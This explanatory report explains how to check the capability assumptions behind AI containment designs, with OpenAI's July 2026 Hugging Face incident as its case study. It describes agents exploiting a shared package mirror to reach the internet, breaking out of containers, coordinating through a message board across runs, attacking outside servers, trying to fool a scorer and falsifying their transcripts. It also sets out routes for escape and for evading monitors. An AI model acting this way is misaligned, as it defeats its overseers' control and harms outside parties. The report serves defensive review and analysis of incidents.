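# Checking What AI Containment Designs Assume About Model Capabilities Against Dangerous-Capability Evaluations

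## What a containment design assumes about the model inside it

A containment design is a written plan of the barriers, permissions and monitoring meant to keep an AI model's actions inside a set environment. Laboratories write these plans for models that work as agents, which run commands, install software and edit files over many steps with little supervision. Most of a plan describes equipment and rules. A typical line might read, "agents install packages only through the internal mirror". The mirror is an internal server that supplies packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, so the agents' machines don't need to contact the internet.

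A package mirror is a program that processes whatever the agents send it, and in many set-ups it has an internet connection so that it can fetch packages it does not yet hold. A design that relies on the mirror to keep agents off the internet therefore works only if the model cannot make the mirror do something other than hand out packages. This assumes a limit on the model's skill at attacking software, and a design document can easily leave that assumption out. The assumption proved false at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents reached the public internet through a mirror of this kind, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident.

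A capability assumption is a written or implied claim that the model cannot do something, or cannot do it often enough to matter. To judge whether a design will hold, a reviewer has to find these assumptions and compare them with the model's test results.

### The parts of a design

The basic unit is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the model's commands run. The model itself usually runs elsewhere. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the usual arrangement, in which software outside the sandbox manages the model and sends in the commands it requests. An "escape" therefore generally means that the model's commands take effect somewhere they should not. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model itself has been copied elsewhere.

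Containers and virtual machines are two ways to isolate code. A container hides other programs, files and networks from the code inside it, but it shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in that kernel can therefore let the code escape, as The Stack, a technology news site, explained in its coverage of OpenAI. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the hardware helps separate it from the host. Many designs put a container inside a virtual machine to get both kinds of isolation.

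Walls of this sort protect the host. Outbound network controls are a separate measure that limits which addresses the sandbox may contact. The package mirror is an exception to those limits. A service such as the mirror uses credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) to check who is making a request and what they may do. A read credential should let its holder fetch things but not store them. Monitoring means that people or software, often a second model, examine what the model does.

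In OpenAI's research environment before July 2026, each run got its own container, internal mirrors supplied packages, and OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container. OpenAI later wrote that these controls balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time. Its choice of barriers therefore rested partly on a judgement about what the models could do. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes the rebuilt environment, which has virtual machines, perimeters that cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet, and much wider monitoring. OpenAI also has its strongest models attack the system continuously to test whether the barriers hold against their capabilities.

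### An invented example

The following design is invented, but nothing in it is unusual. A laboratory does 20,000 agent runs a month. In each run, one instance of a model works on one task from start to finish, in a container inside its own virtual machine, without internet access. All the runs share one package mirror and one read credential. Each run ends with a 2,000-token report (a token is a word or part of a word), which a monitoring model reads before the laboratory passes it on.

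Five capability assumptions hold this invented design up, and they fall into four common kinds.

| | The invented design assumes that | Kind of assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | the agent cannot exploit the mirror | exploiting particular software |
| A2 | the agent cannot break out of the container and virtual machine | exploiting particular software |
| A3 | runs cannot contact each other | contact between runs |
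| A4 | reports carry no hidden messages | hidden messages |
| A5 | the capability tests showed the model's full ability | sandbagging |

Hardly anyone believes that software this large has no flaws, so A1 and A2 amount to assuming that flaws probably exist but that this model cannot find them or cannot use them. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) checked public vulnerability records and found that every major sandboxing and virtualization product it looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. The model also starts from a better position than an ordinary intruder. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) points out that an outside attacker must first get code to run on the target, whereas the designer of an agent's sandbox lets the agent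 run code there from the start.

A3 matters because designers tend to reason about one agent at a time. If one run can leave something behind for another to find, several runs may together finish a job that is too long for any single run, and the rest can use what one run discovers. The shared mirror is the obvious place to look for material passed between runs.

A4 concerns reports, an output that the design permits. The monitoring model reads every report, so the protection depends on how well it can detect what a report conveys. It would let through any message that a later reader could recover but it could not.

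No wall rests directly on A5, but the evidence for the other four assumptions does. A5 fails if the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms in a test. It can also fail without sandbagging, if the testers give the model poor tools, too little time or an unhelpful prompt. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that developers' published safety policies commonly state an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate a model. A reviewer can use that intention to decide what evidence to ask for, but would need to check each test to see whether the testers achieved it.

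### Cannot, will not, is not connected

Suppose the invented laboratory's document contains the sentence "runs do not communicate with each other". It might mean that the model cannot find a way to communicate between runs, which is a claim about capability. It might mean that the model will not try, which is a claim about propensity (what a model tends to do when it has the choice). Or it might mean that the engineers have set up no link between the runs, which is a claim about configuration.

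Claims about capability, propensity and configuration each need their own evidence. A capability claim needs a test where the model tries as hard as it can. A propensity claim needs observations of what the model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave, preferably when it has no reason to think anyone is watching. An engineer can check a configuration claim without involving the model, by reading the firewall rules and probing the network.

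Confusing a model's capability with its propensity produces bad arguments, and the most common is probably the appeal to a clean record. Six months of logs without an escape attempt are decent evidence about propensity but weak evidence about capability, since the model may be able to escape and never have tried. Marchand and colleagues point out that the risk of exploitation depends on motivation as well as ability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that either can be present without the other. A model may obediently help a malicious user do harm, and a model with no great skills may break rules while trying to be helpful.

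Configuration claims can be false even though they are about equipment. Somebody may have made a mistake, or a connection may exist that nobody thought to list. OpenAI had both problems in the autumn of 2026. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces the company's announcement that a model had got out of an offline training environment on September 20 through a configuration error in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The announcement also reported that OpenAI's own attacking agents had found ways for isolated agents to communicate through side effects in shared hardware. A network diagram would not have shown that second route. Even if nobody had set up a link between the runs, concluding that they could not communicate would have required a further assumption about what the model could discover.

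### Evaluations, inability arguments and safety cases

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. The CSIS primer compares this to measuring a ladder. An actor who wants to cause harm already has a few rungs, such as expertise, money or access, and the evaluation should measure how much of the remaining height the model adds. In a containment design, the actor is the model itself, and the designer has provided the lowest rungs. In the invented example, these are the ability to run code, a mirror that answers requests and a valid credential.

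ExploitGym, an evaluation that OpenAI uses, measures whether a model can discover and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block risky cyber activity in its products, because they would have hidden part of the ability it wanted to measure. Dangerous-capability evaluations themselves take place in sandboxes, so a laboratory must choose the sandbox's barriers before it has the test result. UK AISI acknowledges that it is hard to predict how proficient a model will be.

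An inability argument uses such results to argue that the system is safe because the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, give a strict form of it, in which the system is incapable of the harmful act even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that this must hold even if the system attempts the harm, so the argument does not depend on the system's propensity to cause harm. Goemans and colleagues distinguish it from two other arguments. A control argument is that the system is incapable of the act given the safeguards around it, and a trustworthiness argument is that the system would behave well even if it were capable. The division comes from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*.

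A containment design consists of safeguards, which are a form of control, but the argument that a particular safeguard will stop a particular model usually depends on a claim about what the model cannot do. For example, the design may assume that the model cannot exploit a particular mirror or write a message that a particular monitor misses. A laboratory that no longer claims its model would be harmless without safeguards therefore still makes inability arguments, but about individual barriers, where they are easier to overlook.

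The assumptions a containment design makes about its model belong in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a stated setting. Anthropic has adopted UK AISI's wording, under which the argument must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". An evaluation result from a different environment therefore does not count until someone explains why it carries over.

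Goemans and colleagues build their template from claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Two of their techniques, decomposition and substitution, are enough to handle A1 in the invented design. Decomposition splits a broad claim ("no run acts outside its environment") into narrower ones, one for each route out, including the mirror. It adds the side-claim that the list of routes is complete. Substitution then replaces a claim that nobody can observe directly with one that a test can settle, so "the model cannot exploit the mirror" becomes "the model failed a set of exploitation tasks". This adds the side-claim that the tasks and test conditions resemble real ones. Finally, the writer lists defeaters, the reasons why the evidence might not support the claim. For A1, they would include sandbagging, too small a test budget, and a software update that changes the mirror after the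 test.

The existence of a safety case does not prove that a system is safe. Goemans and colleagues call their template a proof of concept and warn that some of its claims could turn out to be false. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and expresses doubt that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Safety cases have a more modest use, which is to put the side-claims in writing so that a reviewer can check them.

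### Where the problem comes from

Computer scientists studied confinement long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it leaked nothing to the program's owner. He described three kinds of leak. The program can write to storage that an outsider reads later, encode information in a legitimate channel such as the bill for its services, or use a covert channel, which nobody intended for communication. His example of a covert channel was the program's effect on the machine's load. In the invented design, the mirror might serve as storage, the report is a legitimate channel, and the shared hardware may offer covert ones.

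Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program cannot call any other program. He judged this impractical and proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must also be confined or be trusted. Under that rule, the invented laboratory has chosen to trust its mirror, and the requirements for that trust are given in A1. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

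His aim was to confine an arbitrary program, which would make the program's abilities irrelevant. Babcock and colleagues were less ambitious. Their guidelines distinguish heavy containment, which is suitable for a superintelligent system but very burdensome, from medium and light versions that researchers would tolerate in daily work. Heavy containment might, for example, limit the output to a few yes-or-no answers, while light containment includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. They thought light containment was unlikely to suffice against a superintelligence, and expected competition to rule out heavy containment. The invented design is mostly light on their scale, with some medium-level supervision.

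When the strength of the barriers depends on the model's assumed ability, someone has to measure that ability. Babcock and colleagues therefore called for upper and lower bounds on an AI's capacity to find particular types of vulnerability. Dangerous-capability evaluations now provide lower bounds fairly easily, because a model that succeeds has shown the ability. Containment needs upper bounds, which are much harder to get.

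A reviewer's work on a design then runs roughly in this order:

1. Read the design for everything it needs the model to be unable to do, and enter each item in an assumption register, a table that also records what depends on it, the evidence for it and its expiry date.
2. Separate out the claims about propensity and configuration, which need other evidence.
3. Rewrite each capability assumption so that a test could refute it.
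4. Compare it with the evaluations that already exist, and test the actual sandbox where they do not fit.
5. Ask whether the model's failures in those tests reflect a lack of ability.
6. Work out the risk across all the occasions that deployment will offer.
7. Set the date or event after which the finding lapses.
8. Accept the design, repair it or reject it.

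## How the assumptions behind OpenAI's test environment failed in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment much like the invented one and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline starting in April, and three outside researchers published their own account of how the agents behaved. With these two sources, a reader can list what a real design assumed about its models and compare those assumptions with the evidence at each date.

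### The environment and what it assumed

OpenAI ran the ExploitGym test in its general research environment. In each task, the agent must exploit a given vulnerability in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in separate containers without direct internet access and used JFrog's Artifactory as their package mirror. Many workloads used the same Artifactory credential. For some other work, OpenAI added a web cache that fetched internet pages under centrally set rules. OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters for ExploitGym.

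Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The risks OpenAI listed for its network controls included unauthorised outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility of what a model did on the network, but not contact between runs.

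OpenAI's report does not list its assumptions about model capabilities, so the second column of this table lists assumptions inferred from the design. OpenAI found some of the evidence in the third column only afterwards.

| Design feature | Assumption it implied | Evidence available before July 8 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared internal server supplies packages | The model cannot make the server do anything else | Agents had reached the internet through it by May 26 and gained administrator control of it on June 26 | Agents found new flaws in the rebuilt server and reached the internet again |
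| Each run has its own container, with no link to other runs | Runs cannot contact each other | An agent stored a file on the server on April 20, and another left a message there on May 12 | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files |
| Outbound rules block the internet | The model cannot get a permitted service to reach the internet for it | The breach of May 26 | The rules refused a direct attempt on July 9, and the agent went through the package server instead |
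| The container separates the agent from the machine around it | The model cannot break out | OpenAI reports no such breakout before this date | Two agents independently took control of the surrounding virtual machine on July 9 |
| Transcripts record what each run did | The model cannot falsify the record | Neither account dates any tampering before July 8 | About 7% of the transcripts that outsiders examined contained some false entries |

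When an agent that had already taken over its virtual machine tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's outbound rules blocked it, as configured. A reviewer who tested only that route would have passed the design and missed its weak point, which was the exception that let the package server through.

Isolation between runs failed without any exploit. The permissions that an agent needed to install packages also let it leave messages on the server. As the outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, understood it, JFrog had not explicitly designed Artifactory to keep its users from communicating. Even a perfect measurement of the models' hacking skill would not have revealed this problem, but an engineer could have found it by trying to store something from one run and read it from another.

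### The warning signs, April to July

OpenAI reconstructed much of the sequence afterwards, and its report often leaves out when staff first learned of an event, so it is unfair to assume that someone made a wrong decision on every date below. But a reviewer who had been keeping an assumption register and had seen the logs would have changed an entry after each event.

On April 20 an agent wrote a file to Artifactory, the first such write OpenAI knows of. The design treated the server as a source of downloads. Since the runs shared it, one run might find anything another could store there. The reviewer should have struck out the claim that runs could not contact each other and asked for either read-only access for agents or separate storage for each run.

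The next sign came on May 8, during a training run in which an agent had to complete an ordinary office spreadsheet using online documents it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to reach the documents and tried to make Artifactory contact the outside world on its behalf. It failed, but a single failure is weak evidence of inability. The attempt also showed that OpenAI could not count on a model to leave the server alone just because nobody had told it to attack anything. From then on, the design relied entirely on the model's lack of skill. That assumption needed to be tested by having a strong model try as hard as it could to get through Artifactory.

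On May 12 another agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking whether anyone could upload it. By the next day other agents were finding such notes and writing their own, using the credential OpenAI had given them. OpenAI calls the result a message board. The notes showed that agents in different runs could communicate and did, so reviewers needed to redo any risk estimate that treated the runs as separate.

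By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. An internal team noticed the board and some forbidden internet access at about the same time. In an unrelated workload, agents that had the web cache found Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed publicly, and used them to set up a relay on that site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion.

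After May 26, the claim that agents could not exploit the package server was false. A reviewer should have withdrawn approval for every workload that relied on that claim, starting with those that ran without cyber filters. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation run. OpenAI's report does not explain what the internal team did with its observation, and the decision it describes to let a run continue came a month later.

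That decision followed an alert on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a systematic probe for reachable network services. Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before through a flaw in how it renewed credentials, but nobody had discovered this yet. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach further into the network. The on-call staff correctly identified two broken assumptions but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The design apparently didn't specify what to do when an assumption failed. It needed a stopping rule, agreed before the test, that would end the run if there was contact between runs or misuse of the server, regardless of the on-call staff's judgment.

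Heavy agent traffic brought Artifactory down late on July 4. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and plug-ins that could run commands, which meant agents had administrator control. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the paths to the flaw and reported it to JFrog. It resumed cyber evaluations on July 7.

This restart looks like the most serious mistake in the sequence. The repair closed the flaws OpenAI knew about, but the design depended on the models being unable to find any usable flaw. They had already found at least two, and patching those gave no reason to think they couldn't find a third. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand the importance of contact between agents, although responders had described the board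 on June 27. So the repair addressed the server's security but did little to stop agents from using it to pass messages. Before any restart, a reviewer should have required OpenAI either to remove Artifactory from the high-risk runs or to show that the remaining barriers would hold if an agent controlled the server.

An agent reached a public website just after midnight UTC on July 8, about three hours after the earliest runs in the outside researchers' data had started. By that evening agents also had a new message board, this time without the shared credential. There was now nothing left to assess, and the right change was to end the test, but OpenAI did not know that it needed to. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Over the next three days, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on its production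 servers and copy four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until July 20. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

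### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, about 94% of them never used the board, so a small minority caused the barrier between runs to fail.

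That minority organised quickly. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. Some agents gave out assignments, and others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task because the results might help the rest. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A score for one agent working on one task does not measure what agents can achieve as a group.

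OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online when they attacked Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, however, they mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI was not using such a check, and the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

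An AI classifier labeled a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The two motives overlap heavily, and the investigators had no time to check the labels closely. Although OpenAI's simpler description isn't exactly wrong, the investigators' version is more worrying for containment because it means that agents will attack outside systems to get past an obstacle that exists only in their own reasoning. A designer could not have predicted that by listing what the tasks required.

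Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but very few held back. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. Nobody should therefore count on some agents to report others.

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that an agent had falsified the record of a command or its output. All the cases they saw were small, obvious trials of the technique, and setting it up left visible traces, but they could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI handed over, but neither Wijk and colleagues nor OpenAI says whether they do. Until this is settled, reviewers should check transcripts against a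 record the agent cannot reach.

The rate among all the agents launched was probably far lower than 7%. OpenAI had picked most of these transcripts by searching for agents that used the main board, where the technique circulated.

### The limits of that inquiry

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI restricted the inquiry to June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later, so the investigators can't confirm most of the warning signs above. The inquiry also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or OpenAI's planned repairs. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they flag in the text.

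Wijk and colleagues acknowledge two further weaknesses. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and they write that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and found that its analysis often favoured the agent in the transcript. They could not query the internal model that had carried out most of the attack.

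Critics said the inquiry's team was too small and its scope too narrow. Some objected to calling it independent, since OpenAI controlled access and could remove material. They argued that serious incidents need something like an air-accident investigation, with access that the company cannot withdraw. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps in their data.

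These limits weaken some findings more than others. The message counts come from a copy of the board. The investigators looked for the action that wrote each of 100 randomly sampled messages, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. This is good evidence of how many agents were in contact. The conclusions about motive and concealment deserve less weight because they depend much more on an AI's interpretation of other AIs.

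### Impossible tasks and the "rare confluence"

OpenAI's explanation starts with the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In many of the unsolved tasks, the vulnerability that the agent had to use probably cannot produce the flag. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work, and it had given some of them far larger budgets than its customers get.

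OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It names impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goal. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it has kept updating, OpenAI says it first understood the intrusion as a security problem and later as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

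Each of those conditions had occurred before, though. The agents of May 8 and May 12 also had tasks they could not complete, in training runs that had nothing to do with ExploitGym. OpenAI admits that faults in its infrastructure and the scale of training make it hard to ensure that every task has a proper solution. It had deliberately trained the internal model for persistence. Its review of one training run found that unauthorised communication between agents occurred at a fairly steady rate throughout, while the more serious kind rose sharply. Although what happened in July may well have been unusual in scale, it arose from ordinary conditions, and a designer who expects blocked tasks, persistent agents and a shared server should expect them together.

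OpenAI also argues that its production safeguards would have caught the problem. It says its filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as high-risk. In preliminary experiments, when OpenAI ran the models with the software and instructions of its coding product, their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on.

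If these results hold up, they should reassure people who use the product, but they are only weak evidence about the test environment, where OpenAI had deliberately left the safeguards out. To see a model's full ability, a laboratory has to run it without some of its protections, so the barriers around the test must be strong enough on their own. The hundredfold drop is also evidence about the model's propensity, not its capability. No outsider has checked the figures, since the METR and Redwood inquiry did not cover safeguards. OpenAI appears to accept part of this, because it has since rebuilt the environment on the assumption that agents may take over individual services.

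According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article from October, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors later examined how OpenAI's test awarded marks. An agent that could not solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating, so it had no marks to lose by trying to cheat. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the behaviour. It fits the concentration on unsolved tasks, where honest work would not have earned a passing mark. Better marking might make agents less inclined to look for a way out, but it would not make the package server harder to exploit.

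California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since gone to court to challenge the idea that the attack was a rare event. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, from Turkey's public broadcaster, reported that he sued OpenAI on November 16 and that his office called the attack foreseeable. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, compared with the 27 it had made public. That figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

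The September 20 escape came after OpenAI had begun to strengthen its barriers. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster since June at noticing that an assumption had failed, but still had no rule that would end a run as soon as that happened.

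## Finding the assumptions a design document leaves unstated

A reviewer checking a design before anyone uses it has to find its unstated assumptions without being able to learn from an incident like the one at OpenAI.

### Why assumptions go unwritten

In the early 1990s RAND, an American research institute, studied a draft of the US Army's plan for how it would fight up to 15 years later. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how RAND's analysts read the planning documents, questioned their writers and agreed with them on 23 assumptions, 15 of which were stated in the documents. Dewar and colleagues print nine of the 23 as examples. They thought only the unstated ones arguably mattered, meaning that the Army would have to change its plan significantly if they proved false. One of these was that American long-range weapons would be effective. They expected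 the most disruption from judgements that an organisation has come to treat as facts.

Security analysts also leave assumptions out because an analysis has to stop somewhere. Haley, Laney and colleagues (2005), in *Using trust assumptions with security requirements*, imagine computers that must keep running for eight hours after a power cut. The analyst adds backup generators. She could investigate whether the manufacturer left a way for an attacker to switch them off, but she will probably trust the manufacturer. Haley and colleagues call this a trust assumption. They want analysts to record, for each one, the component it concerns, its preconditions, the reason for believing it and the security requirement it helps to meet. A package mirror is easy to treat the same way, as a bought product that needs no further analysis.

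Haley and colleagues tried this on a specification for online card payments and wrote down four assumptions about who could see or use a customer's card details. They found two of them unjustified. A third was that the merchant could not read the details it passed to the bank, but the specification's diagram showed the bank's system sending them back to the merchant. Writing that assumption down and comparing it with the diagram was enough to refute it without running a test.

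Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, collected 640 assumptions from 91 master's students and five experts who had all looked for threats to the same document-delivery service. The analysts used 59% of the assumptions to exclude a threat from further study, yet about 70% of the entries gave only a fact about the system, such as "passwords are encrypted", and not its effect on the analysis. If such a fact is false, nobody can tell which threats to reconsider. Only about 4% of the entries mentioned an attacker explicitly, and another 5% did so implicitly. In a containment design the attacker is the model, so assumptions about its capabilities are the kind these analysts seldom wrote down.

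The percentages may not carry over to AI laboratories. Nearly all the participants were students, they had two and a half hours, and the exercise left out the category of threat that includes sandbox escapes. On the other hand, the researchers gave them a sheet for assumptions, which people writing design documents don't usually have.

### Wording that should stop a reader

A reviewer can start by searching the text for a few phrases.

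- "Isolated" needs an object and a means. A virtual machine may isolate a run from the host but not from a server that every run uses.
- "Read-only" may describe what a credential permits, what the designer intended or what the server really does. The reviewer should also ask whether one reader's activity leaves anything that another reader can see.
- "Only used for" describes a purpose. OpenAI's package server was only meant for packages.
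- "Would be detected" leaves out who would notice, how often they would miss it and whether they could act in time.

"Internal" also belongs on the list. One of Van Landuyt and Joosen's participants ruled out tampering with certain data because it travelled over a local network. That assumption is reasonable when attackers are outside the network, but an AI agent starts inside it.

Searching for these phrases is a quick way to start, but a design can depend on a limit to the model's ability without using any of them. To find the remaining assumptions, a reviewer needs a method that covers the whole system.

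### STRIDE: following the data

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). Kohnfelder and Garg introduced it at Microsoft, according to *TRACE* (2026), a survey and proposal on threat-modelling methods. The analyst first draws a data-flow diagram. *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021) explains that the diagram has four symbols, for processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties. The analyst then goes through the diagram element by element or interaction by interaction and considers which of the six threats apply.

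For containment, she should ask at each point what the model would need to be able to do. In the invented design, the questions about the package mirror would be:

- Could an agent pass for another user of the mirror?
- Could it alter a package that others will install?
- Could it act without leaving a reliable record?
- Could it read anything about other runs?
- Could it bring the mirror down?
- Could it make the mirror act on its behalf, for instance by contacting the internet?

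Some answers depend on equipment rather than skill. All the invented runs share one credential, so the mirror can't use it to tell them apart, and an agent needs no skill to pass for another. The answer to the last question is "no" only if the agent cannot exploit the mirror's software, which is assumption A1.

Analysts usually place the attacker outside the system. Van Landuyt and Joosen's participants, for example, had a diagram with a boundary around the service and considered only threats from outside it. A reviewer of a containment design must instead draw the boundary around the agent and include at least two runs. A diagram with one agent, one mirror and one monitoring model looks complete, but it has no second agent to receive a message, so the reviewer never asks about contact between runs. Shared hardware is also easy to miss, because a data-flow diagram normally shows only intended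 flows.

*TRACE* lists this dependence on the quality of the diagram among STRIDE's known weaknesses, along with the large number of threats it generates and its categories' failure to indicate who is acting. Some shortcuts for reducing the number of threats make STRIDE worse at finding unstated assumptions. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) describes a variant in which analysts skip threats to any element they assume a security mechanism already protects, so if they mark the virtual machine as protected, they'll never write down A2.

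### Attack trees: asking why a branch stops

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal, branches into ways of reaching it, and breaks each of those into steps. Some branches are alternatives, any one of which is enough, while others are steps the attacker must all complete. STRIDE comes with ready-made trees for each kind of threat, and Van Landuyt and Joosen call these threat trees.

For the invented design, the goal at the top is "a model's action takes effect outside its environment". The routes below it go through the mirror, the sandbox walls and the report. The designer has probably split the route through the mirror into several steps, but the route through the walls may end after one line, "break out of the virtual machine", because nobody thought it worth pursuing.

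The reviewer should ask why the branch stops there. The designer may have checked that no connection exists, which is a configuration claim, or may think the model would not try, which is a propensity claim. If neither reason applies, the designer is assuming the model isn't capable enough, and the reviewer enters that assumption in the register as A2.

The shape of the tree also determines how much depends on each assumption. If any one route is enough for the attacker, every assumption that closes a route must hold, but if the attacker has to complete every step, the design holds as long as one step remains impossible. An agent that must escape the container and then the virtual machine faces two obstacles, so the reviewer should split A2 into two claims when testing it.

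If nobody thought of a branch, it doesn't appear in the tree, and the design looks safe from that attack. Trees also tend to be drawn as if one attacker carries out every step. If several runs can share the steps, together they may be able to complete a route that is too long for one of them.

### STPA: starting from an unsafe action

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering, where accidents often happen even though every component works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, maps who or what controls each process, looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and works out the scenarios that would cause those actions. In the third step, she considers four ways each action could be unsafe: it is not taken when needed, it causes harm when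 taken, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or ends too soon.

One control action in the invented design is to delete the virtual machine when a run ends. The designer expects this to remove everything the run produced except its report. Even a successful deletion would be unsafe if the run had left something on the mirror that a later run could find. This scenario requires agents that can leave and recognise messages, and the design relies solely on A3, the assumption that they can't. A data-flow diagram of a single run would not show this problem, but a reviewer can find it by following one run through to its end.

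The most detailed published use on a frontier AI system is by Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. He took a published sketch of a safety case by Korbak and colleagues, in which an AI company uses an agent it doesn't trust for its own research. The agent can read and write files in a code store and browse the web, and the danger is that it sends secret code out of the company. Mylius started from 18 hazards, followed one of them, and worked four unsafe control actions through to their causes:

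- Staff detect an attempt to send out code but delay the shutdown, because of commercial pressure and because security staff lack the authority to insist.
- The software that resets the agent's memory between tasks has a bug, and nothing checks that the reset worked.
- The agent persuades a human auditor to approve a suspicious piece of work.
- The agent makes small changes to files it is allowed to edit, and so carries information past the memory reset.

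Mylius traced the last of these to the designers, who wrongly assumed that the agent would use the files only for its proper work. OpenAI's package server, which agents turned into a message board the year after his paper, is a similar case. Mylius had considered an agent that passes information only to itself across tasks, but in both cases the designers assumed that agents would use a storage area only for its intended purpose.

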